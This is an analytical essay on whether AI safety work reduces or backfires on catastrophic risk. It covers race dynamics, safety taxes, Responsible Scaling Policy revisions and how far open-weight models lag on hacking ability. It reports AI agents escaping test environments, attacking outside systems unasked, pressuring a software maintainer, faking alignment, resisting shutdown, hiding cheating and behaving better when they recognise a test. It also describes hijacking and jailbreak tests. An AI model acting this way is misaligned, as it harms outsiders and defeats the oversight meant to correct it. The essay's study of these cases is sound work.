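If development stops at the first failure, and a failure may never happen, a 20 percent chance of failure at each level is worse than either 50 or 5 percent. Reducing the chance from 50 to 20 percent prevents many small accidents that would have stopped development early, so the largest accident becomes more likely. Reducing it to 5 percent gives the best result, because there is then an 81 percent chance of no failure at any level. Safety work that starts from 50 percent helps only if it gets the chance below about 9 percent.

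If failure at the top level is certain to happen eventually, every improvement in safety at the lower levels increases the expected damage. That assumption alone turns a warning about half-measures into a case against all safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons why safety is unlikely to keep up with AI's growing power. Safety depends on fallible people to write the rules and the code. It also needs increasing precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI's power to protect grew as fast as its power to harm, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief period when the power to harm was greater could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

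These are good reasons to expect failures, but they do not make a failure certain. If the chance of failure began at 5 percent and halved at each new level, the chance of ever failing would stay below 10 percent, however many levels there were. But if the possible damage also grew tenfold at each level without limit, the expected damage would keep rising. That is why the philosophers stress that the harm may have no upper limit, and that AI might do worse things to people than kill them.

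Two of them later wrote *AI Survival Stories* with Simon Goldstein, about ways humanity might survive very powerful AI. Rory Svarc replied in *Defending Alignment* that the paper fails to show that alignment is likely to fail. AI systems may come into conflict with people without destroying them, as nation-states do with one another. And some of the examples of training going wrong are mild. In one, a model that had learned to work out sums asked the user a needless question before answering. Svarc doesn't show that alignment will succeed, but doubt about its success isn't enough to support the climber argument.

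The argument also works only if the first failure ends the climb, or at least changes what happens afterwards. If development continues after every failure, as in the table's last column, safety always helps. Even if failure at the top is certain, safety helps a little because it prevents some smaller accidents. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then be bigger. They reply that an early disaster might prevent later ones by frightening people into taking precautions, and that AI that seems safe might attract more money and reach the final disaster sooner. But they concede that the question becomes complicated.

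If a careful developer withheld safety measures and had a small accident, less careful developers might carry on. The accident would save lives only if it frightened governments or companies into stopping all developers.

In an online discussion of *AI Safety*, one commenter objected that the main safety measure people such as Yudkowsky call for is a halt. A halt is like persuading the climber to come down, which the argument supports. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences. They also allow that some measures are like handles fixed to the cliff, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she falls. Such measures could be worth having even if they help her climb higher. Confining an AI to a closed computing environment, which both prevents failures and limits their damage, might be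 one.

### Four ways to backfire, and what could prevent them

Guest and colleagues propose remedies for each of the four ways they think alignment work could backfire, and they do not assume that disaster is certain.

The *relative progress problem* arises when alignment work advances AI's abilities more than its safeguards. Alignment work can raise profits and produce technical ideas that help developers build stronger models. One team that found a way for models to handle longer texts credited interpretability research as an inspiration. Warnings about powerful AI can also make people want to build it, and concern about the risks played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Guest and colleagues suggest that funders ask outside experts to look for such effects before supporting a project. They also suggest sharing some risky findings only with people who work on safeguards,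 but admit that this makes it harder for others to check the research.

Work that makes a system look safer than it is can create a *false sense of security*. In one experiment, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people rating it. Work that succeeds on today's models can also mislead if people assume it will succeed on stronger ones. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not use human feedback to fix its chatbot Sydney, because Sydney's threats to users alerted many people to the problem without doing much harm. They want outside auditors to check important systems, and researchers to say whether they expect a method to keep working as AI improves.

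In the *dangerous valley*, a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose a release would earn the developer $1 billion and benefit society by $2 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the developer $5 billion and society $100 billion. The developer can expect to gain from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 percent, but society can expect to gain only if it is below 2 percent. At 30 percent, the developer does not release the system. If safety work reduces the chance to 10 percent, the developer releases it, and society gets a $2 billion benefit but faces an expected loss of $10 billion. Unlike in Dai's argument, the developer may fully understand the remaining danger but not bear most of the cost. Licensing could let a regulator block such releases.

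The *bad principal problem* arises when whoever controls an aligned system wants to do harm with it. A totalitarian government could use obedient AI for mass surveillance, for example, and better alignment would make the system more useful to that government and less likely to harm it by accident. But if the developer means well and the danger comes from users, better alignment with the developer's wishes reduces misuse. Guest and colleagues propose denying malicious groups access to large computing clusters and to the weights of the most powerful models. They also propose preparing society for attacks, for instance by using AI to fix software flaws before others exploit them.

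They judge that public support for alignment work would still be highly beneficial, but they do not estimate the benefits or the harms. Their conclusion also depends on remedies that alignment researchers mostly cannot supply. Funders can choose projects carefully, and companies can hire auditors, but only governments can license releases or control who uses the largest computing clusters. A researcher who publishes a better way to make models obey cannot count on any government to keep it from a malicious developer.

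## The case that work on today's models is the way to make later ones safe

Defenders of current safety work expect the dangerous system to descend from today's models, and they think one of today's leading companies may well build it. Most critics picture a separate system, built later by somebody else. If the defenders are right, the leading companies' current models are the best place to find out what goes wrong. The defenders also hope that good methods will spread to less careful developers, and that careful developers can use trustworthy AI to protect everyone from the systems that stay dangerous.

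### The leaders will probably get there first

An AI would have to be very capable to cause a catastrophe against its developer's wishes, and the leading developers have the most capable models first. During the months their lead lasts, only their models could cause such a catastrophe. A careful company among them could therefore make a fatal mistake before any careless company has a model that dangerous.

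Some of the most worrying behaviour of 2026 appeared at the frontier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model, meant to work alone for long periods, that escaped a closed computing environment during an internal test and posted its results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. He adds that milder incidents have happened at Anthropic.

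The argument is weaker for misuse, since a careful company's filters may prevent harm only until a rival releases a similar model without them. It also supports working on the strongest models, whoever owns them, and their developer may not be the most careful one.

### Learning from models that exist

Google DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), depends on *continuity*, the assumption that AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Researchers can then try a safety method on each generation of models, notice when a new ability breaks one of the method's assumptions, and fix the method before the next generation arrives. If AI instead went in a single leap from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, Shah and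 colleagues think they would very likely have missed some major problem. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work* that the 2025 paper was still the best account of their team's overall vision, and that the team now focused more on getting its work into production.

OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, so it practised for that moment by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, and at first withheld its early model GPT-2. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and that it learns from each system how to make the next safe.

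The model that got out of its closed environment shows how this can work. OpenAI paused internal use and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because a harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look harmless. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only cases that it judged minor. The sample was small and OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, but its existing tests had not revealed these failures, and it would probably not have found them by studying older models that gave up sooner.

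Safe models can also help with safety research. People will struggle to supervise a system more capable than they are, so Shah and colleagues plan to use AI to help check AI. They think that once AI does much of the research on AI, progress may become so fast that AI will have to take over some of the safety work too. Progress can be this fast and still be continuous, because continuity limits how much ability jumps from one model to the next, not how many models appear in a year. But a developer can hand over safety research only to a model it trusts, since an untrustworthy one could sabotage the work or hide its findings. OpenAI believes greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, but concedes that nobody has proved it.

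Yudkowsky's objection that humanity must get it right on the first attempt has some force here, because developers have so far learned only from failures they could survive. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who now works at Anthropic, calls this the "King Lear problem", after the king who gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him and found out what they were like only once they had power over him. An AI may likewise behave well while people can switch it off, and training it out of visible misbehaviour may only teach it to hide its aims. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. Shah and colleagues aim their plan at AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults at most mental work, and leave the new risks of superintelligence to future research. Their argument is therefore much stronger for the next few generations of models than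 for the systems that Yudkowsky and Nielsen fear most.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky applied the same idea of learning by doing to companies' safety rules. He noted that nuclear regulators can put numbers on a narrow set of known risks, whereas AI could go wrong in many ways that nobody has yet observed. Equally mature methods for AI could take decades to develop. He wanted companies to publish rough rules early, then test and revise them, as they do with their products. Most of these rules were "if-then commitments", which say what protections a company will add if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

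### Making safety cheap enough to spread

The *safety tax* is the money, speed or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. Less careful developers may reject a safety method with a high tax but accept one with a low tax, so research that lowers the tax can change what they do, even if nobody persuades them to care more about safety.

Suppose four developers will adopt a safety method only if it costs at most 1, 3, 6 and 10 percent, respectively. If the method costs 8 percent, only one of them adopts it. At 4 percent two do, and at 0.5 percent all four do. Each developer's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without the method and a 5 percent chance with it, and the risks are independent. The last column of the table adds a fifth developer, also with a 10 percent risk, who gains from having no safeguards.

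| Safety tax | Developers who adopt the method | Total risk from the four | Total risk including the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 | 30.7% | 37.7% |
| 4% | 2 | 26.9% | 34.2% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 18.5% | 26.7% |

Cutting the method's overhead from 8 percent to 0.5 percent doesn't make it work any better, but it lowers the total risk from the four developers by more than a third. If a perfect method had an overhead of 8 percent, only one developer would use it, and the total risk would still be 27.1 percent.

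The fifth developer, which might be an army that wants a model for cyberattacks, wouldn't make its system safe however little extra effort that took. Karnofsky also worried about developers who would simply rather not make the effort. He wrote in 2022 that even if a safe system took only about 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one, the situation would be nerve-racking, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

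Amodei thinks competition can also make developers willing to give up more for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt Anthropic's published safety methods and copy its practices to attract staff. When people choose Anthropic over other companies because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. He says that after a few candidates do so, the companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his rivals, but there is some independent evidence that practices spread. In 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted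 similar frameworks, and that these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Laws could eventually reach developers who would not copy a practice voluntarily. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. He therefore looks for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protection if it can do so at comparable or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

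GovAI counted 11 companies with published frameworks, but a company can publish a framework without making its models safer. Developers also don't always adopt safeguards that cost little, as GLM-5.2's lack of refusals shows. The safety methods that spread most easily are those that make money, and Nielsen thinks companies would develop those anyway. The tax argument therefore works best for research that could lower the cost of methods that are already fairly cheap but still too expensive for indifferent developers to adopt.

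### Containing the developers who remain

In 2022, Karnofsky proposed a way to deal with developers who don't use any safety method. He divided the companies and governments that might build powerful AI into cautious actors, who take the danger of AI with harmful goals of its own very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. He hoped the cautious actors together would always have enough power for *containment*: stopping the others from deploying dangerous systems, or stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe.

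He compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners. If the cautious actors hurry, they may step on a mine themselves. If they stop, the incautious ones keep running, and will probably end up with the more powerful AI. Karnofsky suggested that cautious actors should:

- put more work into alignment than they need to sell their products
- measure how dangerous AI systems are, and show others
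- make agreements, or even merge, to avoid racing each other
- share safety findings widely but keep dangerous information from incautious developers
- help governments to find and stop dangerous projects anywhere in the world
- deploy powerful systems quickly once they are confident that the systems are safe, to protect people from other developers' AI

Safe AI might find and fix security holes before a dangerous AI could use them. It might also carry out safety research, help governments watch for dangerous projects, and make it harder for a misaligned AI to earn money or gain allies.

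Karnofsky would share some findings more widely than others. He would publish warnings and methods that reduce risk, since even an incautious developer might use them. He would be more selective with demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous AI could become, because they might make others race harder, and he would never release the weights of a dangerous model. When a safety finding would also make AI more capable, he suggested that companies could sometimes share it privately with other cautious companies. Somebody would then have to decide which companies count as cautious, and private sharing would also keep a useful method from the careless developers whom proponents of the safety-tax argument hope to reach.

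This approach depends on alignment, because a powerful system that its owners can't trust may itself cause the catastrophe. Karnofsky warned that making AI safe enough for this purpose could take much more work, and different work, than making it safe enough to sell. If he is right, that is a reason to prioritise methods such as using some AI systems to check others, or examining a model's internal computations, over further refining chatbots' behaviour.

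It also depends on how far ahead the cautious developers are. Karnofsky considered a case where a leading company has at least six months, but less than two years, before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI. In hacking, the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 was only five months. The cautious developers might also overestimate their own safety. Karnofsky noted that a developer could easily persuade itself that its systems were safer than everyone else's and that it should therefore go ahead.

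### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Anthropic uses a similar argument to explain why it builds frontier AI. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and purpose of its model Claude, calls this position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic thinks it is better to have laboratories focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least protected would set the pace and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. A company that paused would still have its existing models, so this must mean losing either the chance to study newer ones or the money to pay for the research.

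Yudkowsky and Soares reply that existing models already give alignment researchers enough to study. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, another supplement to their book, they list behaviour that they say nobody fully understands. Microsoft's Sydney threatened users, and other models have encouraged delusions, cheated and tried to hide their cheating. In experiments, models have pretended to share their developers' aims, resorted to blackmail and resisted being shut down. They think studying such behaviour could occupy researchers for decades. Any executive who built AI only to study alignment, they say, has succeeded and "can stop pushing". They also consider current methods of building AI a dead end for alignment, and would like researchers to look for other methods.

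Amodei agrees that there is now plenty to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that slowing AI down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models were too weak to deceive or act coherently. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that even one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He wants AI companies to slow down, but he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because it would delay great benefits and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that would also apply to those states.

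The better reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that stronger models fail in new ways, as OpenAI's did when it kept looking for a way around a barrier. But if nobody built stronger models, nobody would need to learn how they fail, so the research is a reason to build them only if somebody else is going to build them anyway. The laboratories' case for working at the frontier and the complaint that their safety work is a distraction therefore both assume that less careful developers will carry on whatever the careful ones do.

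Neither side's argument is a reason to do less safety research on today's models. Yudkowsky and Soares want more of it, but they object to using it as a reason to build the next generation of models.

### What racing does to a careful developer

A company that must stay near the front of a race may stop being careful, and Anthropic's critics think this has already begun. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, and that it later released models that it said did push the frontier. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did, but the 2026 version does not. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes this as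 abandoning a promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when racing is most tempting. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it doesn't promise one.

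Karnofsky defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He doubts that any frontier company would stop for long on its own because of such a policy. Some companies not far behind would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also thinks the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgment. Admitting that a model had crossed a danger line could have forced the company to stop, so it was under enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. A pause might not alarm anyone, either. When Anthropic added safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

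He expects achievable public targets to do more good than a threat to stop. The old policy had one such target, which was to make it hard to trick Anthropic's models into helping with these weapons. He credits that target with protections the company would not otherwise have built, though he isn't sure they were worth the effort. GovAI also would rather a company be honest about what it will do than make promises it won't keep, but it thinks the effect of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

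These are reasonable defences of the new policy, but they largely concede the critics' point about racing. If even the companies that worry most about catastrophe will not stop alone, a developer's good intentions protect the public only as far as competition allows. Amodei also accepts part of this in his November 2026 essay, where he writes that Anthropic can raise other companies' standards most effectively when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the company's record justifies its strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

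Many people inside the companies now want outside help. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. In his September essay, Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and for their governments to seek similar arrangements with authoritarian states. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needs pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such an agreement would ease the pressure these companies put on one another, but it would also give any developer outside it more time to catch up.

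## How far behind less careful developers are, and how careful anyone is

An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would hold only until outsiders caught up. Nobody can measure how long that would take for less careful developers as a group, because nobody has a list of them and some may work in secret. Researchers instead measure how far the best open-weight models lag the frontier. These models are a reasonable stand-in, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. But the measurements don't cover careless companies with closed models, secret military projects, or thieves, who would be no further behind than the model they stole.

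### Counting the months

*Open-weight models*, a page collecting estimates by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For hacking abilities alone, it gives six to seven months in October 2026. That figure comes from different tests, so it does not show that the lag is growing.

The general estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For each day in a period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The time since that date is the day's lag, and Epoch AI averages these lags over the period. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months, which Epoch AI estimated was equivalent to about 7 points on the index.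 For January to May 2026, it found a gap of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The estimated lag depends on what counts as "clearly better". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag in 2026 would be six months instead of four. When Epoch compared Chinese with American models, it counted scores within one point as equal and found an average lag of seven months since 2023. The longest gap was 14 months, between the release of GPT-4 and the first Chinese model to beat it.

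AISI measured hacking ability separately in July 2026, with two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. The second used simulated computer networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a company network with about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

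AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. Overall, it found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Which tests are used matters even more when the developer chooses them. According to DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the lag at about eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly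 worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. The table shows how far behind the frontier each model was at its release.

| Who tested, and what | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, on tests it chose | about 2 months | 2 months or less |
| CAISI, general ability | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
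| AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |

Epoch also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. That would make Epoch's estimates of the gap too short. But CAISI is an American government body, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's report on V4 Pro showed China falling further behind, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap.

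### Whether the gap is closing

In April 2026, before AISI published its estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make the same jump. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, made at least part of it. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on software flaws in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

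Other tests put GLM-5.3 further back. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. The Straits Times reports an American government estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the longer figure in Epoch's list. Four to seven months therefore seems a fair range for hacking in the second half of 2026.

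By the end of the year, estimates of general ability supported opposite conclusions. Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer, compared open-weight models released since May 2024 with earlier closed ones, using one version of an Artificial Analysis index throughout. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Most other open-weight models were two to six months behind at release.

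On a newer version of the firm's main index, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could grow to nine months. Part of the difference may arise because a fixed set of older tests no longer separates the strongest models well, or because a new set includes tasks that Chinese companies have not yet worked on.

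Past rates of progress also don't establish how the gap will change. In September 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit that makes Firefox and advocates open models, estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones from the length of the tasks each can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a lag of 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year.

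But by November the United States had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. American developers had also made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Laws and company decisions can therefore lengthen or shorten the lag within months.

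### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these comparisons start from the date a frontier model becomes public, but its developer has it earlier. Suppose a leading company finishes a model in January, uses it internally, and releases it in April. If a rival releases an equally good model in August, outside testers will measure a lag of four months. But the rival reached that level seven months after the leader, unless it also held its model back before release.

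Epoch AI says its estimates of the lag may also be too short because leading companies do not always release their most capable models, whether for safety or for commercial reasons. Internal models can already do harm, as in the Hugging Face incident that Amodei recalled. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an internal test. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was more capable, according to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*, which calls the break-in the first reported case of its kind. So a longer true lag isn't entirely reassuring, because the strongest models are running inside the leading companies during those extra months.

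After a model's weights are released, it also takes time before an ordinary person can run it. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and Mozilla lists a setup for it with at least 64 specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. A company or an army may therefore get a capability within months of the frontier, while a person with one computer may wait closer to a year. That person can rent access to a larger model in the meantime, but the hosting company could notice what they were doing.

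Models behind the frontier can still be dangerous if they are cheap. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each would probably get less far. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

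### How well the models resist misuse

The most direct evidence about care comes from government tests of Chinese models. In July 2026 the British and American institutes (UK AISI and CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They gave it 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and scored how far it got towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

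The difference was greatest at the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the best models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Yet on Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it was released. A developer can evidently be close to the frontier in general ability but much further behind in a particular dangerous skill.

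In "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one because nobody was defending it, alarms had no consequences, and the designers had made sure there was a route through.

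Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, and an ordinary user of the American models would have got less help than the testers did.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused some harmful requests, whereas SaferAI found no refusals. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers used a publicly known trick. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI adds that these results show only how easily someone can misuse the model by asking.

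CAISI also tested *hijacking*, in which someone hides instructions in an email or a document to make an AI agent act against its user. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It resisted newly generated attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

These results look better than those of DeepSeek's models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, that model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The tests were not identical, and one company's improvement is limited evidence about other companies. Still, the newer results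 suggest that a Chinese developer can make an open-weight model much harder to misuse through ordinary requests, at least while its safeguards are intact.

CAISI's choice of comparisons should be treated with some caution, because its job includes advancing American leadership in AI and the announcement of the DeepSeek results quoted the US Commerce Secretary boasting that American AI "dominates". But Britain's AISI helped to test Kimi K3 and reached the same conclusion about the model's safeguards, and its own tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro also met little resistance. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

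### What the careful developers got wrong

These tests mostly measure resistance to misuse, which is only one part of being careful. A careful developer also has to keep its own systems under control, protect its model weights from theft, and find serious faults before release. The American companies' record on control is much less impressive.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking test with internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

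When the institute replayed the scenario, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make the model attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may therefore come partly from better behaviour and partly from recognising the test, and only better behaviour would protect anyone outside a laboratory. The safeguards the institute had switched off might also have stopped the attack, but a company that wants to trust an AI with safety research needs one that behaves well even when a filter fails.

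Chinese models have misbehaved too. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment, according to the American security firm Frontier Security. It also notes similar breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly gave correct answers by copying code from memory after testers had told it not to.

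In September 2026 Reuters counted at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that any such agent had escaped its operators' control by itself, as agents at American companies had. This doesn't show that Chinese companies control their systems better, because American companies have stronger agents and may also investigate and publish more of their failures.

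### Who counts as careful

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours strict limits on AI, grades developers on a wider range of practices in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Grades in the D range went to both American companies (xAI and Meta) and Chinese ones (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba). No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep much stronger AI under control. The experts relied heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that works on safety quietly may get a worse grade than it deserves.

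Z.ai is especially hard to classify. It delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that only selected security partners could use the model at first, in controlled environments. This resembled Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. But these precautions delayed the public release by only a few weeks. By mid-September Z.ai had published the weights, which permanently gave up its control of the model, and Irregular found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks it tested.

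The companies with better grades also release open-weight models. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before launching GPT-5, whose weights it kept private. The open model scored about 141 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. So whether an open release is careless depends on how dangerous the model is when its developer releases it. Z.ai's defenders could add that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself while OpenAI's models were attacking it, as The Next Web reports.

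"Careful" and "less careful" thus describe particular practices better than fixed groups of companies. In the official misuse tests of 2025 and 2026, American closed models generally resisted misuse better than Chinese open-weight ones. But American companies that are among the best at preventing misuse were involved in most of the incidents where AI agents attacked outsiders without being asked to.

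### Much stronger systems

Anyone who believes that a single bad system could cause a catastrophe will care little whether the lag is four months or eight. They will care only that less careful developers eventually catch up, and developers with weak misuse safeguards have so far matched each level of hacking ability within a year. The length of the lag matters much more to a careful developer that wants to use its lead to prepare defences.

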